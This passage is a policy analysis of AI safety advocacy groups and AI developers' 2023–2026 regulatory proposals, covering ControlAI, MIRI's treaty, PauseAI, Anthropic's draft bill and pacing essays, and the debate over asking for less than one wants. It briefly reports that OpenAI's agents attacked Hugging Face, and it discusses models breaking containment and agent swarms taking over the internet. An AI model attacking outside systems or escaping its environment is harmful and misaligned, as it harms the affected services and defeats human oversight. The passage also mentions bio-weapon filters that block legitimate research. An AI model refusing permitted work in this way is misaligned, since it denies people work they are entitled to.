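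Opposing preemption is the most moderate demand possible under the definition used here, because it asks for no change. It also brought the groups their most lopsided success. A group that only has to stop a bill can use every hostile committee and doubtful senator that would be an obstacle if it were trying to pass one.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, a small lobbying organisation in Washington, began with much larger demands. In April 2024 it published a complete model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would create a federal agency to sort AI systems into four levels of concern, and developers would need a permit for the more dangerous ones. Owners of large numbers of advanced chips would have to register them, and officials could order a halt in an emergency. The drafters had considered the feasibility of enforcement, and included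 a short form through which makers of harmless systems, such as weather forecasting software, could get a quick exemption.

No member of Congress introduced the proposal. By 2025 the group's main requests were smaller. It wanted independent national security audits of the most advanced models and supported whistleblower protections and government planning for AI emergencies. It is also listed as a registered supporter of SB 53, which did not require permits and by then no longer required audits.

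The group seems to have adapted as Encode did, but its position changed more. Staff who regularly meet with congressional offices quickly learn which proposals lawmakers won't discuss. The change of government is an equally plausible explanation. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and a licensing agency went from unlikely to nearly hopeless. Either way, the group was responding to its chances of success. As with SB 1047, there was no adopted policy for which anyone could hold it responsible.

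The Center for AI Policy then ran out of money. In May 2025 its director, Jason Green-Lowe, published an appeal for donations, saying the organisation could not go on without them. He followed it with a series of essays arguing that funders of AI safety put too much money into research and too little into lobbying. The appeal did not secure the organisation's future.

The group had already moderated its demands when the money ran out, so the timing doesn't fit the explanation that donors punished an extreme demand. Other groups that asked for far more kept going. Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in blaming funders' priorities, though he may have been right. Donors might equally have thought that Washington had enough groups asking for audits, in which case moderation made this one easier to replace.

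The Center for AI Policy therefore stopped lobbying for lack of funding, but it had earlier reduced its demands to gain influence. A 2026 survey of only the organisations then lobbying Congress would have missed this group, which began by asking for licensing, and would have made the insiders look more uniformly moderate from the start than they were. Donors rather than officials would have caused this omission, quite possibly for reasons unrelated to what the group demanded.

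### ControlAI's two requests

ControlAI is the hardest group to reconcile with the idea that access to lawmakers makes groups moderate. The British-based campaign routinely meets legislators and wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Its demand for a prohibition predates those meetings. In October 2024 its director, Andrea Miotti, and three co-authors published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The plan would forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of their environments, require licenses for training above certain amounts of computing power, and set up international bodies to enforce these rules.

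ControlAI then began the labour-intensive work of asking British parliamentarians for meetings. Staff write to members of every party, usually without an introduction, and brief those who agree to meet. They state the risk of extinction directly instead of leading up to it with fraud or job losses, then ask the legislator to back a public statement. The group also gives its supporters online tools for writing to their own representatives.

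Leticia García Martínez, who gave many of the briefings, described the first half-year in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). She had met more than 70 members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Roughly a third later supported the campaign. Most of the lawmakers had known little about the subject, so the group was often the first to explain it to them. A group that briefs lawmakers before anyone else does has less need to fit its message to what they already think.

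By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians supported the campaign, about 6 per cent of the roughly 1,750 members of the five chambers. That is a lot for a small organisation after a year of work, but far from enough to pass anything.

None of them appears to be a serving minister. When the Guardian reported on the campaign that month, the best-known supporters were former ministers, including Des Browne, a Labour peer and former defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative peer and former environment minister. About 120 members of the Commons and Lords, or some 8 per cent, hold government posts, so a random group of 100 members would include around eight of them. Their absence isn't random, because ministers must defend the government's position in public, and one who signed an outside campaign for a stricter law would soon be asked to withdraw the signature or resign.

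ControlAI's campaign has access mainly to backbenchers and peers, who can speak freely but decide little. Insider groups become more moderate by dealing with officials who have to write rules and need proposals they can use. Backbenchers and peers need a reason to care and a statement they are willing to sign, rather than a usable draft.

That sentence is also milder than the group's own demand. Parliamentarians support a statement that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, and that specialised AI benefits science and medicine. The statement's request is for the government to keep its promise to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A legislator can agree with all of this and still oppose a 20-year prohibition. Labour had made that promise in its manifesto, so the request was close to party policy for a Labour MP.

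ControlAI openly calls for a prohibition in its plans and briefings, but it collects signatures for something closer to existing policy. Like Encode, it asks for less when it needs a politician to act. The number of supporters is therefore weak evidence of support for a prohibition, and it would be a mistake to report that 100 parliamentarians want one.

The group's beliefs still explain its larger demand better than anything else. It had settled on prohibition before its first briefings and still held to it after a year of meetings in which all the signatures were for a weaker demand. Funding may help sustain the larger demand, since the group's backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long worried about extinction from AI and has no reason to object to strong demands. But donors who share a group's beliefs are at least as likely to have chosen the group because of its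 demand as to have caused the group to make it.

ControlAI has not had to answer for the results of its proposals, because Britain has adopted none of them. Suppose a British department started drafting a frontier AI bill and invited the group to help write the clauses. If the group then proposed something well short of prohibition, that would show that its current boldness depends a good deal on the kind of access it has had.

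### Detail in MIRI's treaty and PauseAI's proposals

MIRI spent most of its existence on technical research and turned to policy and public communication only after 2023. As it did so, its proposals became much longer but no milder, which is evidence against the idea that seeking influence makes a group more moderate.

In March 2023 MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote in Time magazine that governments should shut down all large training runs worldwide, including those run by militaries. He also wanted governments to track every advanced chip sold and cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lowering the cap as methods improve. He was prepared for a country to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. The essay gave no number for the cap and said little about how anyone would inspect a data centre.

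In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep the hardware in a facility open to inspection. The treaty would also prohibit research that could lead to superintelligence or make violations harder to detect.

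These numbers show that a proposal can become much more detailed without becoming more moderate. California's laws begin to apply at 10²⁶ operations and require only paperwork and care, while MIRI's treaty would forbid training at a hundredth of that amount. Sixteen H100s cost around half a million dollars when the draft appeared, so the inspectors' list would include many universities and small companies. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter called for stopping at the level of GPT-4, which by common estimates took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, twenty times the treaty's limit.

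Some demands also softened slightly. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had suggested a threshold of eight advanced chips, two months before the treaty set it at sixteen. The treaty also keeps existing AI applications available and would end once development could proceed safely, so it belongs with the conditional pauses on the scale of demands, not the permanent bans. This end condition looks more like a clarification than a retreat, since Yudkowsky probably never meant his "indefinite" moratorium to last forever.

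The extra detail answers the objection that nobody could enforce a halt, but not the objection that no government would agree to one. It may even make agreement less likely, since a threshold of 16 chips gives opponents something definite to attack. The researchers acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist. A group tailoring its demand to what officials would accept would be unlikely to publish that admission alongside its proposal. MIRI seems to believe that anything much weaker would fail to prevent extinction, so it would see no value in a moderate treaty even if one were certain to pass.

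MIRI also had at least some access to lawmakers before it wrote the treaty. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, took part in a closed Senate forum on AI risk in December 2023, and in September 2026 he signed the joint letter on audits in a personal capacity. This is a small sign of the same split that ControlAI manages with two texts. A person at MIRI can tell senators that audits would be an improvement while the organisation keeps saying they are nowhere near enough.

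PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023 and now has national branches, has kept its proposals much shorter. It asks for a treaty that would halt the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can build them safely and under democratic control, with an international agency to enforce it. Early on, it gave rough tests for what counts as more powerful, such as training with more than 10²⁵ operations. The proposal leaves out most of what MIRI's treaty covers, including who inspects which chips and what happens to a country that refuses.

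Pause campaigners have a reasonable defence for making short demands without legislative detail. They see their job as showing politicians that the public wants AI development to stop, and legislatures have their own drafters to write the clauses. A short demand is also harder to misunderstand and gives lobbyists fewer details to attack. But it leaves a persuaded official without a detailed proposal to act on, and a group that doesn't provide one will struggle to become a regular adviser, even to sympathetic officials.

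PauseAI's membership makes its demand for a pause difficult to change. Felix De Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US, told Transformer that the group welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided that they agree with its proposed solutions. A climate or consumer organisation can swap one policy for another and keep most of its supporters because they joined for the broader cause, but PauseAI's members joined to support a pause. De Simone also said that climate campaigning had taught him not to trust industry or let it set the narrative, so a compromise would look suspicious to him if companies could accept it.

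PauseAI's British branch has asked for less than a pause when seeking lawmakers' support. In August 2025 it published an open letter criticising Google for failing to release safety information promptly for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, despite having promised at an international summit to do so for new models. It asked Google to honour that promise and be clearer about its testing, and sixty British parliamentarians signed the letter. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported the accusation without mentioning a pause, because the letter was about disclosure, the lowest step on the scale.

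A PauseAI branch asked 60 legislators to sign a request for something other than a pause. It did not lower its own main demand to get their signatures, and nobody seems to have minded the difference. Belief and membership best explain why PauseAI asks for a pause in its own name, while the prospect of influence explains its request to the legislators.

Joseph Miller, who leads the British branch, told Transformer that he takes hope from the campaign against slavery, which changed the public's mind quickly. That campaign is a good precedent for combining public pressure with work in Parliament, but a strange one for refusing to compromise. The committee formed in London in 1787 wanted slavery to end, but it campaigned against the slave trade instead because it thought Parliament might abolish that. Parliament did so in 1807 and took about three more decades to free the people who were already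 enslaved.

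## AI developers that propose rules for their own industry

An AI developer would lose revenue for as long as a pause lasted, while an advocacy group that wins a pause keeps its office and staff even if the pause turns out to be a mistake. Developers also have influence, since congressional offices ask them what a workable law would look like. They therefore seem to offer the best test of whether organizations make modest demands when they are accountable for the results.

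A strict law costs an AI developer money even if it works as intended, because a company that has to hold back its best model loses sales whether or not the delay prevents any harm. A minister, by contrast, can take credit for a law that succeeds. Commercial interest would therefore also lead developers to propose modest rules, even if they had no fear of bad results.

Developers also answer mainly for their models and only indirectly for the laws they propose. If a weak law failed to stop a model from causing a disaster, voters could blame Congress, but the victims would sue the company that built the model. This gives developers some reason to want strict rules, especially for their rivals, because one company's disaster could turn the public against all of them.

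### Anthropic from February to September

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of safety rules the company writes for itself. It used to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

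A company that pauses alone bears all the losses from pausing, and the world becomes little safer if its rivals carry on. The world may even become less safe if those rivals are more reckless. A company could therefore have dropped the pledge whether it cared only about sales or only about making the world safer. In a reply to a critic, Amodei later defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

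Over the same months, Anthropic's demands on government grew. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei admitted that the company had been asking for less than it thought necessary. He wrote that transparency laws and export controls on chips were "not enough", but had "felt like all that was possible". He now wanted a law modelled on aviation safety. Outside examiners would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

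Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* judged that the company's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington and expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the June framework covered only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly research budget above $1 billion. This weakens the accusation, because rules meant to keep start-ups out of the market would have applied to them. However, a mid-sized competitor would still face the full cost of compliance as soon as it met these criteria.

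In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) asked for slower progress across the whole industry because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

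Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on pace, with government help because some such agreements are legally difficult (presumably under competition law). Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting. He thought the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023 had made little sense at the time, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from such weak models, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

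OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In *Frontier Overhangs*, the technology analyst Thompson (2026) wrote that calls to slow down might be sincere, but that a slower pace would also suit the leading companies because it would give them time to work through the backlogs that fast-improving models create. If he is right, even a demand to slow down is weak evidence that a company is acting against its commercial interest.

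### The draft bill

In October, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reported that an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. It also noted that the company had spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

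The table compares the draft with Amodei's June and November proposals. The middle column is based on Baker Botts and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

| | June essay and framework | October draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Only if the federal law is at least as strict as the framework's strongest measures | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Federal law mainly a floor; states free to go further in most areas |
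| Who can block a model | The government, drawing on an outside assessment | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| Risk needed to block it | "Unacceptable" risk in any of four areas | Foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | "Unacceptable" risk to the public |
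| Sources of risk that count | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated research | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control | Biology, cybersecurity, loss of control, national security |
| Private evaluators | Authorised and inspected by the government | Registered with the Commerce Department; developers may pay them | Licensed by the government |

In every row, the draft's proposals are less demanding than those in the essays on either side of it. The draft also omits automated research, the danger that worried Amodei most in September.

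The first row is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier condition for preemption. Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, pointed out that the draft was weaker than the June framework and in some places weaker than existing state laws, so by the company's own standard it should not have overridden any of them. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects his comments and other early reactions. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic had lobbied members of Congress that year against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, and that this had annoyed the White House.

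Nathan Calvin of Encode had accepted a Californian law that included no power to block models, but he objected that this bill would remove existing protections. As he read it, states could no longer enforce laws or court orders that suspended a dangerous model, and federal officials would face an "absurdly high bar". The head of the agency would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Calvin concluded that passing the bill would leave the country less protected than it is under existing law.

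Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, was milder. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and preferred its rules on evaluators' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act. But the FRONTIER Act gave the government far more power to write rules and shut down models, and politics had moved towards safety since July. He was most surprised that the government would not license the evaluators. He argued that without licences, evaluators will compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome inspections.

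### Anthropic's explanation

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, published a defence that Mowshowitz answered point by point. Cimino said policymakers had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted passed. Some of Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new that the company had not worked out how to turn them into law.

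On preemption, he said some members of Congress had deep reservations about any bill that did not limit state or federal regulation. Anthropic would revise the text so that states kept an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators. On blocking, he wanted a court to act quickly in an emergency, as it can over urgent workplace dangers, but also to prevent abuse of a substantial power. He said the thresholds came directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

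Mowshowitz thought the comparison with workplace safety was wrong because a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to stop a model first and argue about it in court afterwards, as the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes. He also noted that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information about what was happening inside the company.

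He went too far in saying that an incident like the attack on Hugging Face would trigger nothing under the draft. According to Cimino, a developer would have to report any model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems. The $1 billion damage threshold might not be much of an obstacle to using the power to block, since a more capable swarm would exceed it a hundred times over if Amodei's September forecast was right. The word "imminent" would be a bigger one, because a judge would have to predict an attack that the system's own developer had not predicted.

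Cimino's explanation resembles one Encode could give for SB 53, which is that an actor that wants a law asks for what the legislature might pass. This explains why the draft contains no speed limit, but not why it asks for less than the FRONTIER Act, which already had sponsors from both parties.

One possible reason, Bullock suggested, is that a company that distrusts the executive branch might weaken the powers a hostile president could most easily abuse. Anthropic had grounds for distrust after export controls forced it to suspend two of its models in June (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Cimino insisted that the draft left export controls and other national security powers alone, so it is unclear whether it would prevent another suspension like the one in June.

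Distrust of the president is both a commercial motive and a concern about the results of a blocking law, because a politically motivated shutdown under that law would be a bad outcome and would hurt Anthropic's business.

Anthropic's timing is harder to defend. Mowshowitz asked why anyone should accept July's compromise in October, when the case for action was much stronger and Congress was about to change hands. A company seeking the strongest law it could get should have waited a few weeks for the election, whereas hurrying made sense if it wanted a mild law with preemption. But the polls could be wrong, and Cimino could reply that Anthropic was responding to requests from the offices.

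### The essay of 30 November

After Democrats had won both chambers, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a federal law:

1. Developers assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models, and the government can block releases, training and internal use.
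3. Evaluators embedded in each company have roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days at first, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and an agency could extend the wait.
5. The government blocks models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

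The essay gives no figures for the thresholds in the fifth principle, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei would have a qualified agency set them.

He also wrote that he still thinks a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. The last two are reasons not to want a pause, and the first bears on feasibility only if it means that China would refuse to join or would cheat. A joint pause with inspections might then avoid this problem. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asked Amodei whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone, because his answer would show how much of his opposition is about feasibility.

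Lifland (2026) takes the opposite view in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then negotiate. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

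Amodei added in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is close to the pledge that the company had removed from its policy in February, but Amodei's version includes no test for when the condition is met.

### How much a waiting period would delay

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how long the speed limit would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Both delays are shorter than the extra year or two Amodei had wanted in September.

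The delay is longer than one waiting period because every new generation of models has to go through its own. It is still short because researchers keep working in the meantime with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The 60-day rule produces 2.1 days of delay for each day of waiting, so at that rate a year's delay would require a wait of nearly six months. The wait would probably have to be longer, since the 14-day rule produces 2.6 days of delay for each day of waiting, so longer waits seem to produce less delay per day.

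Lifland's own estimate is that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The two estimates come from the same project's model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation, and Lifland stresses the uncertainty. Still, the model would have to be badly wrong for the initial waiting period to provide the time Amodei said he needed. Amodei left room for an agency to extend the wait substantially, and his fifth principle might add more delay, but without thresholds nobody can estimate how much.

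### What Anthropic did on its own

The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved staff to security work. Lifland's modelling suggests that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

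Commercial interest could explain why Anthropic set a 14-day wait for itself but proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone, since the law would hold back its rivals too. Concern about results could also explain it, if Anthropic thought its rivals were less careful.

The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether these steps were much of a sacrifice for Anthropic. Nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can check the new one, and the company kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The prospectus of 26 October had already listed the postponement among the risks to investors. The post concedes that a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the company probably did postpone something.

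Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the essay. The rise is weak evidence that investors expected going slower not to hurt the company financially, because they had known about the postponement for a month and index funds had to buy the shares that day.

Calvin had made a broader case in October that Anthropic's conduct did not match its warnings. His list of nine complaints included $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the dropped pledge and the draft bill. Amodei replied that some of these were ordinary business, and conceded that the company could have handled others better, the draft bill among them. He then listed decisions that had cost it money:

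- Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, because their skill at hacking called for stronger safeguards. He thought this had probably cost much of a lead of several months.
- Its filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise looser ones.
- It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, even through third countries.
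- It argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed.

Mowshowitz accepted that these decisions were costly but thought that other considerations had left the company little choice in several cases. The list is fair evidence that Anthropic does not simply maximise this year's revenue. It is weaker evidence about the company's demands on government, because most of the items concern how it runs its own business, and a developer that is careful with its models may still want to decide for itself how careful to be.

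### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, seven weeks after it disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. An analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology complained that the company's June framework presented a sequence of steps as a list of obligations and did not state the steps' prerequisites. A government that enacted the framework as written could not enforce some of the duties until it had built the means to check compliance.

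By late November OpenAI was relying more on agreements between companies. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published a proposal to limit superintelligence through standards that companies would set among themselves, with no specific role for government, according to Diario TI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

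In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve. He welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code, so a company could presumably stay within the limit while making its models much more capable.

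### Executives and employees

Executives and researchers at the same company share its commercial interests, at least if both own shares, but the executives take most of the blame when something goes wrong. If being accountable makes people more moderate, we should expect researchers to propose stricter rules than executives do.

The largest statement by staff shows no such gap. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, lists Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki among the signatories, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Because a chief executive and a junior engineer could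 both sign the letter, it is little evidence of what either would ask for alone. Six weeks later Amodei said that companies must slow down now, so at Anthropic the most accountable person was asking for more than the staff had asked for together.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so he gave up money. His case shows that commercial interest does not stop everyone with a stake in a developer from speaking out. It can't show whether accountability had been restraining him, because he gave up his job and his shares together, and his warning was about the size of the danger and did not itself demand a particular law.

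Employees who are willing to speak out also tend to leave, so those who remain are more likely to agree with the executives. The same selection effect makes insider groups look uniformly moderate.

### Separating accountability from commercial interest

Part of the difficulty is that accountability affects a company largely through lost money. If its model causes a disaster, it loses customers and pays damages in lawsuits. A developer pays to comply with a rule even when the rule works, but pays for a bad result only if something goes wrong.

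A developer that fears bad results should support a rule that is expensive but likely to work, while one that fears expense should oppose it. Licences for evaluators come close to such a rule. Strict evaluators are a nuisance to the companies they inspect, but they make it less likely that anyone's model causes a disaster, and a president would find it harder to abuse a licensing system than a power to shut models down. Amodei asked for government approval of evaluators in June and again in November, but the draft bill, the only one of the three documents written as law, required only registration.

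This suggests commercial interest, but not very strongly. Cimino said that Anthropic was still looking for ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators, so the omission may only mean that the work was unfinished. The evidence is also limited to one provision in one draft, which the company promised to revise.

Amodei's position on liability is evidence against both explanations. In November he wrote that a company that complies with an AI law should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company that wanted to save money or avoid blame would have asked for immunity in exchange for compliance. He may have thought that liability makes companies more careful. But the evidence is weak, because existing law already holds companies liable, so he was asking for no change, and writing an essay takes little effort.

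A cleaner test would change a developer's accountability without changing its compliance costs. If a law gave developers immunity from lawsuits but kept all their duties, and they then asked for bolder rules, that would show that fear of blame had been holding them back. Anthropic went through no such change in 2026. Its stock market listing increased both the pressure to limit costs and the risk of blame, because it brought in shareholders who want profits and exposed the company to lawsuits over misleading statements.

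The attack on Hugging Face sharply raised accountability, above all for OpenAI, and the demands that followed were larger. Amodei named the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace. If blame for a dangerous product has any effect, it seems to push developers towards stricter rules, whereas fear of blame for a failed policy should do the opposite. But the attack also changed what Congress would consider and what developers believed about their own models, so blame may have had little to do with the larger demands.

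As a more practical test, Bullock suggested on the day of the November essay that someone write the bill Amodei described and ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it, Common Dreams reported. He praised the essay but pointed out that Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill, its own draft, which did almost none of what the essay recommends. Amodei had promised to make passing as much of his five principles as possible a top priority, with states largely free to go further, but Bullock predicted that the company would oppose strong bills.

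If Anthropic backed such a bill with money and lobbyists, commercial interest would explain its behaviour much less well. Opposition would be harder to interpret, because the company could say it feared the bill would backfire, so its specific objections would matter. An objection to the president's power to shut down models could reflect either commercial interest or a sincere fear that the bill would backfire, but an objection to licensed evaluators, or to letting states pass stricter rules, would be hard to explain except by cost. American lobbying reports list the bills a company worked on but not the side it took, so outsiders would need a public letter of support or another leak to learn Anthropic's position.

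## Reasons for and against asking for less than one wants

When Amodei admitted in June 2026 that Anthropic had been asking for less than it thought necessary, he partly confirmed an accusation that was almost three years old. In October 2023 Connor Leahy, then head of the AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabe published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. Leahy and Gabe had spoken to many people in AI safety who privately wanted AI development to stop, thought a stop was infeasible, and therefore asked in public for something smaller. Their main example was public support for responsible scaling policies like Anthropic's. Their argument runs as follows:

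1. Many people in AI safety believe that a saner world would already have stopped progress towards AGI, and that there is otherwise a more than 10 per cent chance that everyone dies.
2. They keep quiet about this and praise smaller measures, so politicians and journalists conclude that the experts are content for development to continue.
3. Hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive.
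4. The silence itself makes a halt less feasible, because anyone who calls for one seems to be alone.
5. People who want a halt should therefore say so, even if they lose influence by it.

Many of the replies disputed the claim about what people believed. Leahy and Gabe had called the silence of Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop scaling policies, the loudest of all. He published his view the same day in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023). He wrote that a global, lasting and enforced pause that also covered some computing hardware would significantly reduce the risk if the world were united behind it. He was unsure whether a pause on training in the West alone would help, since developers could quickly catch up afterwards using the hardware that had accumulated. He also thought that a very good scaling policy might cut the risk tenfold.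 One commenter found that figure "wild", but someone who believes it has a sincere reason to campaign for scaling policies first.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, made a similar statement in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He wrote that the world would pause now if it were up to him, but that he was less certain about a partial pause. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company. So two prominent supporters of scaling policies said publicly that they would like a pause of some kind, and both continued to support those policies.

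Part of the dispute was about what people meant by a pause. One reply to Leahy and Gabe pointed out that stopping large training runs is very different from asking chipmakers such as Nvidia to more or less shut down, and that many people doubt stopping training runs would help much. Another commenter worried that the accusation would make ordinary disagreement look like secret dishonesty.

### Is a modest demand dishonest?

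According to the most popular reply on one forum, someone who wants a $20 minimum wage, for example, can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and this isn't dishonest unless they deny elsewhere that they would prefer $20. In *On Lies and Liars*, Gabe was disappointed by critics who said omissions are not lies. One had argued that courts ask witnesses for "the whole truth" because leaving something out does not count as lying.

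By Leahy and Gabe's definition, whether asking for less is misleading depends on what listeners can be expected to conclude. When a union campaigns for $15, people don't infer that it would turn down $20. The groups that wrote to the Senate in September 2026 described their safeguards as a minimum, so a senator had no reason to think that was all they wanted. A group would be misleading listeners if it called audits sufficient while believing they were nowhere near enough.

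The situation is also different when someone asks directly about the danger. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then turned to the effect on jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. Another witness, Gary Marcus, told the senators that Altman had not named his worst fear, and Altman then said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". One commenter thought Leahy and Gabe's tone too combative but still counted this as a lie of omission. Altman may have been less worried by then than his old remark suggested, but the senators could not have learned that from his answer.

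Honesty is therefore a strong reason for advocates to say how dangerous they think AI is, but a much weaker reason to ask for every policy they want. An advocate can tell a legislator that AI may well kill everyone and still honestly ask for only an audit law. A group that would be content with audits but demands a ban in order to get them misleads officials as much as one that understates the danger.

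### Does silence make a halt less feasible?

Leahy and Gabe complained that people had repeatedly told them they were a minority. Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position, and Christiano's organisation, ARC, had called its own proposal a "pragmatic middle ground". Leahy and Gabe argued that the experts who feel trapped by the Overton window are the ones who set its limits.

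Outsiders could well underestimate how many employees of AI developers want a halt. Suppose that 100 employees of one developer would each sign a call for a halt if at least ten colleagues had already signed. Nobody signs first, and an outsider concludes that none of them wants a halt. After the superintelligence statement of October 2025, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, tried to get around this problem by inviting employees to tell him privately that they would sign if some number of their colleagues did (Tegmark 2025, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*). Someone at a leading company had told Tegmark that he would have signed if he had not feared for his career.

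An OpenAI employee replied that nobody there should expect harmful consequences from signing, and that, as far as they knew, colleagues who had supported SB 1047 had faced no pushback. The employee did not sign because, in their view, superintelligence has no agreed definition and a prohibition would drive development into secrecy. So not everyone who didn't sign was a supporter afraid of the consequences.

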